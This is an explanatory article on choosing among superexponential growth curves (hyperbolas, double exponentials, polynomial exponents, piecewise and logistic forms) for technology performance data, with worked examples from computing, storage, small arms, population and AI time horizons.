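# Choosing between superexponential curves for technology growth data

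## What superexponential growth is and why the choice of curve matters

Many technologies improve exponentially, which means that their performance grows at a steady percentage rate and doubles at roughly regular intervals. The best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), it has held for more than half a century.

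Some technologies seem to have grown superexponentially over long periods, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Several curves can describe this growth, and their forecasts differ much more than their fits to past data. This problem arises with data on computers and storage media, on small arms over eight centuries, and on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

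### Performance series and record series

A performance series is a set of dated measurements of how well a technology does its job. For information storage, the measure might be the amount of data that fits into a given volume, in megabits per cubic centimetre. For computers, it might be the number of calculations per second. Such measures allow comparisons between machines that have almost nothing else in common. The Computer History Museum's *The Storage Engine* covers punched cards, magnetic tape and modern magnetic devices that pack more than a trillion bits into the area of a postage stamp, and all of them can be compared by how many bits they hold per unit of volume. Transistor counts measure performance less directly because, as Our World in Data points out, the number of transistors matters to users only through its effect on the speed and cost of computing.

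A record series keeps only the points that beat every earlier one. Suppose five computers, built in successive years, perform 10, 30, 20, 80 and 60 calculations per second. The record series is 10, 30, 80. Such a series can never fall, even if the typical machine gets slower. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested six record series in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They preferred records because historical data have many gaps, and a researcher who wants only the best machine at each date does not have to track the others.

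Forecasters have long used records. The Technium, a website about technology, describes how in 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speeds of the fastest aircraft over time. New planes took decades to design and deliver, so the generals wanted an idea of what to fund. The series began with the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, at 6.8 kilometres per hour. It reached 60 kilometres per hour two years later and passed 1,000 in 1947.

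### Logarithms, growth rates and doubling times

Performance data often cover an enormous range. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* reports that the price of storage fell by thirteen orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten trillion, between 1955 and 2015. If storage per dollar were plotted on an ordinary axis, almost every point would lie along the bottom and the last few would rise steeply at the right-hand edge. A logarithmic axis solves this by giving equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On such a chart, an exponential is a straight line, a superexponential curve bends upwards, and a curve that grows more slowly than an exponential bends downwards.

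The growth rate is the slope of that line, or more exactly the slope of the natural logarithm of performance against time. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the growth rate at a given moment. A doubling time of two years, as in Moore's Law, means a growth rate of about 0.35 per year. (In everyday terms that is 41 per cent a year; the two figures differ because of compounding.)

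AI Impacts reports that storage prices fell tenfold every 4.6 years on average over sixty years. By the same arithmetic, storage per dollar grew at a rate of 0.50 per year, doubling about every 1.4 years. But AI Impacts also notes that prices barely dropped between 2011 and 2015, so the doubling time at the end of the period was far longer.

The growth rate of the aircraft speed record also fell. The record doubled about every eight months on average between 1903 and 1905, but took about ten years to double between 1905 and 1947. Speed kept rising throughout, and rose a great deal in kilometres per hour, but growth is superexponential only if the growth rate itself increases.

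The table below compares two hypothetical technologies that both start with a performance of 1 in year 0. One doubles every ten years. The other also takes ten years to double the first time, but each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before.

| Performance reaches | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 4 | year 20 | year 18 |
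| 8 | year 30 | year 24.4 |
| 16 | year 40 | year 29.5 |
| 32 | year 50 | year 33.6 |
| 64 | year 60 | year 36.9 |
| 1,024 | year 100 | year 44.6 |

In year 18, an observer would struggle to tell the two technologies apart because the second is only two years ahead. By the tenth doubling, it is more than 50 years ahead.

### Fitting a curve

To forecast from a performance series, analysts usually fit a curve to the past data and extend it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, calls this trend extrapolation and notes that its success depends on picking a suitable curve. The analyst chooses the type of curve, and a computer then adjusts a few numbers to bring that curve as close to the data as possible. For an exponential, those numbers are the starting level and the growth rate. Analysts may also compare several types of curve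 and try to pick the best.

A residual is the difference between an observation and the fitted curve. Measuring this difference in logarithms makes sense for performance data. If the curve gives 100 megabits per cubic centimetre for some year and the best device of that year stored 120, the residual is the natural logarithm of 120/100, or 0.18. A device that stored 83 would have a residual of about −0.19. On this scale, an error of a given proportion counts the same for punched cards as for magnetic disks.

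Likelihood combines the residuals into a single score. To compute it, the analyst adds an error model, which describes how far observations tend to scatter around the curve, and calculates how probable the observed data would be if both the curve and the error model were correct. For continuous measurements, the result is a probability density, which can be greater than 1. Suppose there are two observations with independent errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. Curve A leaves residuals of 0.1 and −0.1. The density at each is 1.76, and multiplying the two gives a likelihood of about 3.1. Curve B leaves residuals of 0.3 and −0.2, for a likelihood of about 0.8, so the data are about four times as probable under curve A.

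Likelihood measures how well a curve fits the existing data, so having four times the likelihood of the other curve does not make curve A four times as likely to be true. A third curve that nobody has tried may fit better than both.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value, often because it divides by zero. The second technology in the table has one at year 50. Its doublings take 10 years, then 8, then 6.4 and so on, and any number of them adds up to less than 50 years, so performance passes every finite level before year 50. The finite-time singularity of a fitted curve is the date at which the curve goes to infinity in this way.

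Shrinking doubling times do not always make performance infinite by some finite date. For example, the doublings could take 10 years, 5 years, 3⅓ years, 2½ years and so on, which is 10 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. By year 50 performance would have doubled about 83 times, which is an absurd amount of progress but still finite, and the curve would continue after that.

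The most famous finite-time singularity is in human population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the 1960 paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Time magazine reported when the paper came out that von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people.

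When futurists write about a "singularity", they often don't mean that any quantity becomes infinite. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) used the word for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature. In only one does the rate of progress go to infinity in finite time, and he thought that few people, if any, found that version plausible. He also complained about critics who dismiss the whole idea as unphysical because they assume it needs a mathematical singularity.

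Either notion can apply without the other. Sandberg describes a simple model, drawn from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line and at some point passes a fixed human level, without any acceleration. Conversely, a curve fitted to the storage density of disks may go to infinity in a particular year, but that date is not a forecast of superhuman machines.

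No real technology can reach infinite performance, so a curve with a finite-time singularity must fail at some point. Some economists who model the growth of knowledge accept only equations that rule out infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg objects that a model need not hold forever to be useful, since a curve may describe growth accurately for decades and then fail when something it leaves out begins to matter. This seems right, and it means that an impossible prediction about the future is a poor reason to reject a curve over the years that people have observed. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, go further and treat the fitted date of the singularity as a sign that growth is about to change its character. That claim needs separate evidence, because it assumes that the fitted date carries real information.

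### Close together in the past, far apart in the future

Accelerating curves come in three kinds. Some diverge, meaning they reach infinity at a finite date. Others accelerate forever without diverging. The rest accelerate for a while and then level off towards a ceiling.

The next table gives one invented example of each curve. All three start at 1 in year 0 and reach 32 in year 40. In the divergent curve, the doubling time falls steadily from about 11 years at the start to zero in year 80. In the second, the growth rate doubles every 40 years. In the third, the growth rate rises until year 60 and then declines, and performance approaches a ceiling of about 1.1 million.

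| Year | Divergent | Accelerating without divergence | Eventually levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| 40 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 60 | 1,024 | 565 | 364 |
| 75 | 1,050,000 | 10,400 | 2,300 |
| 80 | infinite | 32,800 | 4,100 |
| 120 | no value | 34 billion | 130,000 |

Suppose the measurements stop in year 40. Until then the three curves differ by at most 4 per cent, whereas the storage device in the earlier example lay 20 per cent above its curve. With scatter of that size, the three would have nearly the same residuals and likelihood. Yet by year 75 the first curve is more than 450 times as high as the third, and by year 120 the second is more than 100,000 times as high as the third. Someone planning for year 75 would get a very different forecast from each curve, with little reason in the forty years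 of data to prefer one.

Nagy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. The several types of curve they fitted to their information-technology series were tightly clustered over the observed years, but the extrapolations "diverge wildly". Other kinds of curve, not just accelerating ones, can have the same problem. MIT News quotes an outside expert who was surprised that, in a later study of many technologies, Moore's Law and Wright's Law fitted the past equally well. Progress depends on time in Moore's Law, and on how much of a product manufacturers have made so far in Wright's Law.

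The 1960 curve for world population matched later data well for a generation. Alan MacEachern, a historian whom Gibbs interviewed, says it began to fail around 1993. When the supposed doomsday arrived, there were a little over 8 billion people, and many governments were worried about low birth rates. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. No one could have predicted that choice from the earlier population figures alone. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) refits the record with data up to 2023. It confirms the accelerating pattern of the past but projects a population peak around 2030 instead of growth to infinity.

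Analysts who agreed that the curve diverges still disagreed about when. Johansen and Sornette, using economic output as well as population, put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, which does not overlap with the 1960 formula's range of 2021 to 2032. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration, lets readers adjust the 1960 formula by hand, and a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well if they change one other number to match. That fit is judged only by eye, so it deserves less weight. The published error margins cover the uncertainty within one formula fitted to one set of data, but not the chance that the formula is the wrong one.

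## Curves that accelerate: hyperbola, double exponential and their relatives

Most formulas for superexponential growth assume feedback, meaning that a technology's growth rate depends on how good the technology already is. Faster computers, for example, help engineers design the next generation. The strength of the feedback determines whether the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. In the formulas below, y is performance, t is time in years and log is the natural logarithm.

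### The Box-Cox family

Suppose that performance grows according to the equation

dy/dt = βy^(1−λ)

where dy/dt is the speed at which performance increases and β is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, βy^(−λ), so the shape parameter λ sets the feedback. If λ is 0, the growth rate is β at every level of performance and growth is exponential. If λ is below 0, the growth rate rises with performance. With λ = −0.2, for instance, it rises with the fifth root of performance, so a technology that has become 32 times better grows twice as fast as it did at the start. If λ is above 0, growth slows down as performance improves.

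To find the curve, we can collect the terms in y on one side, which gives y^(λ−1) dy = β dt, and integrate. The result is that y^λ/λ equals βt plus a constant. If we write the constant as α + 1/λ and multiply by λ, we get y^λ = 1 + λ(α + βt). Taking logarithms then gives the Box-Cox trend:

log y = (1/λ) · log(1 + λ(α + βt))

Here β is the growth rate when y = 1, and α depends on the starting level (it is 0 if y = 1 in year 0). The formula divides by zero when λ = 0, but as λ approaches 0 the right-hand side approaches α + βt, because log(1 + x) is almost equal to x for very small x. This limit is exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

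Nagy and colleagues derived this formula from statistics rather than from a theory of feedback. In 1964 the statisticians Box and Cox proposed replacing y with (y^λ − 1)/λ when data do not suit an ordinary linear regression. If this transformation turns a series into the straight line α + βt, the series follows the trend above. The family is convenient for testing whether growth is exponential, because exponential growth corresponds to λ = 0 and the fitted λ can be positive or negative.

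### Hyperbolas

When λ is negative, the expression 1 + λ(α + βt) shrinks over time and reaches zero at the date

T = −(α + 1/λ)/β

Performance equals this expression raised to the power 1/λ, which is negative, so performance goes to infinity at T. In terms of the time remaining, T − t, the formula is y = C/(T − t)^q, with q = −1/λ and C = (q/β)^q. This is a hyperbola, and T is its finite-time singularity.

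The growth rate of a hyperbola is q/(T − t), so its doubling time is 0.693(T − t)/q. The doubling time falls linearly, with a slope of 0.693λ years per year, and reaches zero at T. The divergent curve tabulated in the introduction has λ = −0.2, α = 0 and β = 0.0625, which gives q = 5 and a singularity in year 80. Its doubling time starts at 11.1 years and falls by 0.14 years each year.

These are doubling times at a given moment. The actual wait is a little shorter because growth speeds up in the meantime, and performance on this curve first doubles after 10.4 years. Each doubling then takes 87 per cent as long as the one before. Every hyperbola has its own fixed percentage. The technology in the introduction, whose doublings each took a fifth less time than the last, follows a hyperbola with q of about 3.1.

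Stronger feedback gives a smaller q. Johansen and Sornette write the growth equation for population p as dp/dt = rp^(1+δ), where δ measures the strength of the feedback, and show that the resulting hyperbola has exponent q = 1/δ. If the relative growth rate is proportional to performance, δ and q are both 1. If it is proportional to the square of performance, δ is 2 and q is ½, not 2.

A larger exponent can also offset a later singularity date. The simplest hyperbola for world population, with q = 1 and a singularity in November 2026, gives a growth rate of about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, when von Foerster published. Johansen and Sornette fitted a hyperbola to population estimates from year 0 to 1998 and got q = 1.9 with a singularity in 2078, half a century later. Their curve gives a growth rate of 1.6 per cent in 1960.

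A hyperbola with a large q is almost an exponential. Suppose we keep the starting growth rate of 0.0625 but raise q from 5 to 50. The singularity moves from year 80 to year 800, and the doubling time falls by only 0.014 years per year. After 40 years, performance reaches 13.0, compared with 12.2 for an exponential with the same initial growth rate and 32 for the hyperbola with q = 5. As q grows without limit, λ approaches 0 and the hyperbola approaches the exponential.

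Johansen and Sornette point out that a quantity reaches a singularity if its growth rate rises with any positive power of the quantity. The Box-Cox family therefore contains no curve that accelerates without diverging. An analyst who fits only this family will get a singularity date whenever the data accelerate at all, so the date alone is not evidence that the true curve diverges.

### Reasons to expect a hyperbola

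The best-known argument for a hyperbola comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population, which Sandberg summarises. Kremer assumed that output depends on technology and labour, and that population expands until output per person is just enough to live on. Better technology therefore supports more people, and the growth rate of population is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of technology. He also assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, since a larger population includes more people with the talent to advance it. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself, which is the Box-Cox equation with λ = −1, so q is 1.

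The result depends on a closed loop in which people improve technology and technology supports more people. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, proposed a similar loop for computing. In his model, cheaper computing power enlarges the effective community of computer scientists, which includes machines, and a larger community brings the price down faster. Sandberg shows that this loop also leads to a finite-time singularity, whose date depends on spending on AI.

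An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it can complete with a stated probability. METR (2026), an organisation that measures time horizons, sees a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, and that growth must therefore eventually become superexponential. Unlike infinite storage density, an infinite time horizon isn't physically absurd, since it would mean that the system could complete tasks of any length. However, the argument doesn't determine q or T, and growth could stay exponential for years before speeding up. METR adds that there is little data on how superexponential the growth would be.

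### The double exponential

The double exponential has the formula

log y = ζ + exp(η + θt)

where ζ, η and θ are constants. Its growth rate is θ·exp(η + θt), which itself grows exponentially at the rate θ. Since exp(η + θt) is the same as log y − ζ, we can also write the growth rate as θ(log y − ζ). Feedback is therefore much weaker than in a hyperbola. Every tenfold improvement in performance adds the same amount to the growth rate, whereas in a hyperbola it multiplies the growth rate by the same factor.

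The doubling time of a double exponential halves every 0.693/θ years. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so performance stays finite at every date. In the introduction's example of a curve that accelerates without diverging, θ is 0.0173, and the doubling time falls from 11.5 years at the start to 5.8 years in year 40 and 2.9 years in year 80. The series of doublings that took 10, 5, 3⅓ and 2½ years behaves almost the same way, because its growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far. The remaining constant, ζ, is a floor for log y. Far enough back in time, log y is almost equal to ζ and performance hardly grows.

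The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did much to popularize this curve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers on a logarithmic axis, and the points bent upwards. He reported that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

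The appendix to Kurzweil's later book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives a formula for this trend in which the base-10 logarithm of calculations per second per $1,000 is 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. By this formula, the doubling time was 2.8 years in 1930, 2.0 years in 1958 and 1.2 years in 2000. Kurzweil extended the curve to forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain.

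### Kurzweil's feedback equations

Kurzweil also tried to explain why growth should take this form. The main quantities in his model are V, the computing power available per unit of cost, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is only exponential growth, at a rate of c₁c₂.

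To get acceleration, he adds the resources that society devotes to computation, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to both N and V, so

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) · W

The growth rate of knowledge is the factor multiplying W, and it increases exponentially because N does. The solution is the double exponential W = W₀·exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)), where c₄ corresponds to θ.

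All the acceleration in this model comes from the resources N, which are assumed to grow at a steady rate. Sandberg objects that it is unclear why knowledge, W, should have no effect on N, since better technology would presumably enlarge the economy that pays for computers. If N rose with even a small positive power of W, the growth rate of knowledge would too, and the model would have a finite-time singularity.

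Another model in Sandberg's review supports this reading. The political scientist Rein Taagepera linked population and technology much as Kremer did, but in his model extra people stop speeding up technology once the population is large. While the population is small, population and technology speed up each other's growth, and growth is hyperbolic. Once the population is large, technology grows exponentially and makes population grow double exponentially, as long as resources last. In both models, the double exponential appears when one quantity drives the growth of another that has no effect on it.

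Kurzweil's second derivation does use a closed loop. He argues that a network with n users is worth about n·log n, because each user gains in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size. Adding an effect of this form to the growth of knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W·log W. Kurzweil writes the solution as exp(e^t), but it should be exp(e^t − 1), as Sandberg gives it. The error is harmless because the two expressions differ only by a constant factor and so have the same doubling times.

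This argument depends on the exact power of the logarithm. Sandberg, discussing similar models by the roboticist Hans Moravec, compares a growth rate of 1 + log W with one of 1 + (log W)². The first gives the double exponential, while the second gives exp(tan t), which goes to infinity when t reaches about 1.57. Any power of the logarithm above 1 produces a singularity, so the double exponential lies on the boundary between curves that reach infinity in finite time and curves that do not. An estimate of how users value a network seems too rough to place growth exactly on that boundary.

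Kurzweil considered it conservative to assume that innovations add up, and he knew that other equations would diverge. He noted that innovations usually multiply each other's effects, as when a better circuit and a better algorithm each make the same calculation several times faster. If each unit of knowledge W multiplies computing power by a factor C, and knowledge grows at a rate equal to computing power, then dW/dt = C^W. Starting from W = 0, computing power is then 1/(1 − t·log C), a hyperbola with q = 1.

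Kurzweil preferred the double exponential because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he thought the trends so far matched a double exponential. The first reason is weak because a double exponential also exceeds physical limits. If the example from the introduction started at one bit, it would pass 10^46 bits by year 200, whereas Sandberg puts the limit for an object of one kilogram and one metre at around 10^43 bits. The second reason supports his choice only if the data can distinguish a double exponential from a hyperbola, and Kurzweil offered no statistical comparison of the two in either text.

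### Quadratic and cubic exponents

Some curves accelerate more gently. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, studied infantry weapons from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. Among other curves, they tried

log y = a + b(t − t₀)²

and the same formula with a cube in place of the square. In the quadratic version, the growth rate is 2b(t − t₀), so it rises in a straight line after the date t₀. In the cubic version, it is 3b(t − t₀)² and rises ever faster. The doubling time shrinks in inverse proportion to the time since t₀, or to the square of that time, and never reaches zero.

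Kott and colleagues justified these curves by simplicity. If the growth rate is not constant, the simplest alternative is a rate that increases by the same amount every year, and the next simplest is a rate that follows a quadratic. They did not derive either curve from a theory of how weapons improve.

They preferred the quadratic. For a composite of muzzle velocity, range, projectile mass and rate of fire, they found that the base-10 logarithm was 1 + 0.00000827 × (year − 1200)². This implies a doubling time of about 182 years in 1300, 46 years in 1600 and 23 years in 2000. The formula doesn't make sense before 1200, where the parabola slopes downward and implies that weapons got worse over time.

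Although these formulas contain only time, we can rewrite them as feedback, with the growth rate depending on the current level of y. Let L be the amount by which log y exceeds its floor (a in the polynomial formulas, ζ in the double exponential). The growth rate is proportional to the square root of L for the quadratic exponent, to L^(2/3) for the cubic, and to L itself for the double exponential. For higher-degree polynomials, the power of L is between ⅔ and 1. If the power is above 1, the curve diverges in finite time. The hyperbola's growth rate rises exponentially with L, which is faster than any power.

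### Piecewise exponentials

Growth might also accelerate in a single step. In a piecewise exponential, log y follows the line α + βt up to a break date τ, and α + βt + γ(t − τ) after it. The growth rate jumps from β to β + γ at the break, so the doubling time drops once and then stays constant. The two lines meet at τ, so performance itself does not jump, and it stays finite at every date.

Analysts who use this curve usually have a historical event in mind. Nagy and colleagues mention the economist William Nordhaus, who found a major break in the computing speed trend around the Second World War. Kott and colleagues fixed their break at 1832, following John Lienhard's argument that technological change sped up drastically in that year. They thought this plausible for small arms because the percussion cap, the Minié ball and the Dreyse gun all appeared between the 1820s and the 1840s.

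Nagy and colleagues estimated the break date in the piecewise exponential by maximum likelihood rather than choosing it themselves. The investor Steve Jurvetson had pointed out to them that people can tell almost any story about a series by choosing where to cut it, and they wanted to avoid that bias. They also declined to treat the fitted dates as technological revolutions. Their main objection to the curve was that if a trend can change once, it can presumably change again, and the formula has no rule for when. A forecast from a piecewise exponential assumes that there will be no more breaks.

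Over very long periods, though, a sequence of exponentials can fit the data better than a hyperbola. Sandberg reports that the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over the last two million years with three exponential modes, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Hanson made the transitions between modes smooth rather than abrupt, and a hyperbola fitted the data less well. If he is right, the growth rate was roughly constant within each era, and the long-run acceleration came from the two transitions.

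### A derivation from extreme-value theory

Nagy and colleagues proposed a theoretical explanation for the Box-Cox trend that uses probability instead of feedback. They start with F(t), the probability that an innovation has arrived by date t, and assume that performance, y, depends on time only through F(t). Unit cost, which they define as 1/y, must then also depend on time only through F(t). If performance is in megabits per dollar, for example, unit cost is in dollars per megabit.

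They next assume that cost is never negative, that it falls as F rises, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. If two independent technologies each have a 10 per cent chance of having arrived, the chance that both have arrived is 1 per cent, so the cost at 1 per cent must be twice the cost at 10 per cent. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that only a logarithm turns multiplied probabilities into added costs in this way, so cost must be −log F(t), apart from a constant factor. An innovation with a 1 per cent chance of having arrived then has a cost of 4.6, compared with 0.69 at 50 per cent and 0.01 at 99 per cent. The corresponding performance values are 0.2, 1.4 and about 100.

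The last assumption concerns F itself. Each innovation has many requirements, and it arrives only when the slowest of them is complete. Its date is thus the maximum of many random dates. Extreme-value theory says that the maximum of many independent random quantities, suitably rescaled, usually approaches one of three types of distribution. A single formula covers all three:

F(t) = exp(−(1 + λ(α + βt))^(−1/λ))

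The cost is −log F(t), and its reciprocal is y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), the Box-Cox trend. If λ is negative, the innovation is certain to have arrived by some finite date. At that date, F is 1, cost is zero and performance is infinite.

The large number of requirements contributes less to this result than it seems to. Suppose all n requirements are independent and have the same distribution of completion dates. The chance that all are complete is the chance for one raised to the nth power, so the additivity rule makes the cost n times the cost for one. Changing n moves the whole performance curve up or down without changing its shape.

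The shape of the performance curve depends on the late end of the distribution of completion dates for a single requirement. If the chance that the requirement is still unfinished eventually falls by a constant percentage every year, performance eventually grows exponentially. If completion dates follow a normal distribution, performance eventually approaches a curve with a quadratic exponent. Extreme-value theory assigns the normal distribution to the exponential case, but that approximation is good only over a limited range of dates. To get a hyperbola, we have to assume that every requirement is finished by some deadline, and that the chance of one being unfinished shrinks as a power of the time left. The singularity then falls on that deadline, and it is hard to see why engineering should have one.

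The logarithmic cost rule also matters, mostly for the early years. If cost were 1 − F instead, the curve would look the same near the end, but performance would barely grow while F was small. Nagy and colleagues give no engineering evidence for either version, and they present the derivation only as a possible explanation. In it, λ can be positive, zero or negative, and they infer its sign from the fitted data. The derivation therefore offers a way to interpret a hyperbola already fitted, but no independent reason to expect one.

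### The formulas side by side

The parameter counts below cover only the curves, not the error model. Kott and colleagues fixed the date of the break in their piecewise exponential in advance, so their version has one fewer parameter to estimate.

| Curve | Formula for log y | Parameters | Doubling time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | α + βt | 2 | Constant at 0.693/β | No |
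| Hyperbola (Box-Cox with λ below 0) | (1/λ)·log(1 + λ(α + βt)) | 3 | Falls in a straight line to zero, with slope 0.693λ | Yes, at −(α + 1/λ)/β |
| Double exponential | ζ + exp(η + θt) | 3 | Halves every 0.693/θ years | No |
| Quadratic exponent (after t₀) | a + b(t − t₀)² | 3 | 0.347/(b(t − t₀)) | No |
| Cubic exponent (after t₀) | a + b(t − t₀)³ | 3 | 0.231/(b(t − t₀)²) | No |
| Piecewise exponential | α + βt, plus γ(t − τ) after τ | 4 | Drops once, from 0.693/β to 0.693/(β + γ) | No |

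## Logistic curves and successions of technologies

None of the curves in the table above slows down, though real technologies often do as they approach a limit. Forecasters usually describe this with an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off towards a ceiling. The best-known S-curve is the logistic. Depending on how it enters the formula for performance, it can rule out superexponential growth or produce decades of it.

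### A single logistic curve

A logistic curve is a solution of the equation

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)

where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when performance is far below it. Dividing by y gives a growth rate of r(1 − y/K). Since y is always rising, the growth rate falls from the start, and a logistic curve in performance is never superexponential.

The fall in a logistic curve's proportional growth rate is easy to miss on an ordinary axis, because the curve bends upwards until y reaches K/2. Suppose that r is 0.35, as in Moore's Law, and K is 1,000. Performance rises by 31.5 units a year when it is 100 and by 87.5 units a year when it is 500. Meanwhile, the doubling time lengthens from 2.2 years to 4.0.

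Other S-curves have the same property. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the general case as dy/dt = k·H(y)·y, where H is a damping term that starts at 1 and declines to zero at the ceiling. The growth rate is k·H(y), which can only fall. So no single S-curve of this kind can describe a period in which performance really grows superexponentially.

### A logistic curve in the logarithm

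The result changes if the logarithm of performance follows the logistic curve. This log-logistic curve has the formula

log y = ζ + R/(1 + exp(−(t − m)/w))

where ζ is the floor, R is the total rise in log y, m is the midpoint and w sets the pace. On a logarithmic chart it is S-shaped, so the growth rate increases until the midpoint and then declines. The highest growth rate is R/(4w).

The third curve in the introduction's comparison is of this type, with R of about 16, w of about 32 years and a midpoint in year 60. Its doubling time falls from 12.0 years at the start to 5.5 years at the midpoint, then returns to 12.0 years by year 120. At the midpoint, performance is 0.03 per cent of its ceiling. A technology on such a curve can start to double more slowly while almost all of its improvement, in ordinary units, is still to come.

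Well before the midpoint, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula is close to the double exponential log y = ζ + R·exp((t − m)/w), with θ = 1/w. If L is again the amount by which each curve's log y exceeds its floor, the double exponential's growth rate is L/w and the log-logistic's is (L/w)(1 − L/R). When the log-logistic has covered 5 per cent of its rise, its growth rate is 10 per cent below that of the matching double exponential at the same date. At the midpoint it is 75 per cent below.

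The resemblance can also last longer than this suggests, because an analyst doesn't know θ and will fit it to the data. During the first 40 years, the log-logistic in the introduction goes from 13 to 35 per cent of its total rise, and a double exponential with θ of 0.017 instead of 0.031 stays within 4 per cent of it throughout.

### Adding exponentials

Acceleration can also come from a mixture of technologies, none of which accelerates. Suppose that y is a sum of exponentials with growth rates g₁, g₂ and so on, and let sᵢ be the share of the total that technology i contributes. The growth rate of the total is the average of the individual rates, weighted by these shares:

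G = Σ sᵢgᵢ

A technology that grows faster than the average gains share, at a speed of sᵢ(gᵢ − G). The growth rate of the total therefore changes at the speed

dG/dt = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − G)gᵢ = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − G)²

The two sums are equal because the deviations gᵢ − G average to zero. The last expression is the variance of the growth rates, weighted by share, and it is also the second derivative of log y. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the rates are equal, so a sum of exponentials with different rates is always superexponential.

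For example, suppose an old technology grows at 10 per cent a year and a new one at 40 per cent, both compounded continuously. In year 0 the old one supplies 99 units of performance and the new one supplies 1.

| Year | Share of the new technology | Growth rate of the total | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.103 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.113 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.151 | 4.6 |
| 15 | 48% | 0.243 | 2.9 |
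| 20 | 80% | 0.341 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 95% | 0.384 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 99.9% | 0.400 | 1.7 |

Growth climbs from one rate to the other and accelerates very little after year 25. An analyst with only the first 20 years of data could not predict this levelling off in the growth rate from the total alone. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls in a straight line. A straight line through the doubling times in years 0 and 20 reaches zero around year 29, but the actual doubling time never falls below 1.73 years.

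The same result explains an exception to the rule about single S-curves. Forecasters often add a constant floor to a logistic curve, and a constant is an exponential with a growth rate of zero. The sum's growth rate can therefore rise at first, as the logistic part grows relative to the constant.

### Records that pass from one technology to the next

A record series takes the value of the best technology at each time, rather than the sum of all of them. If two technologies each grow exponentially, the one that starts behind can take the lead only by growing faster, so the record's growth rate jumps when the lead changes. In the example, the record grows at 0.10 until the new technology overtakes the old one in year 15.3, and at 0.40 from then on. The record is a piecewise exponential, and the sum of the two technologies is a smoothed version of it that is never more than twice as high.

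More technologies can add more steps, but the growth rate still cannot exceed that of the fastest technology. The record therefore keeps accelerating only if ever faster technologies keep arriving. Both the record and the sum can accelerate without feedback between performance and growth, so a superexponential record is weak evidence for the feedback models of the previous section unless the individual technologies also accelerate.

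Real successions are less orderly. A new technology may already be ahead when it first appears, in which case the record jumps and may then grow more slowly than before. An old technology may also level off before its successor arrives. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) describes cascades in which each S-curve begins roughly where the last one ends. Modis calculates that the succession is smoothest when the new process is 3 per cent complete as the old one reaches about 90 per cent.

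A cascade's growth rate need not increase over the long run. If every technology multiplies performance by ten and lasts twenty years, growth slows down and speeds up within each cycle, but the long-run trend is exponential. The trend is superexponential only if the cycles get shorter or the gains get larger.

### Sums and products of logistic curves

When the components are themselves logistic, each gᵢ declines over time, and the growth rate of their sum changes at the speed

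dG/dt = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − G)² + Σ sᵢ·dgᵢ/dt

The first term, the variance, raises growth, and the second, the average slowdown of the components, lowers it. A sum of logistic curves can therefore grow superexponentially for a while when a large, fast-growing wave takes over from an older one, but this ends as the new wave approaches its ceiling.

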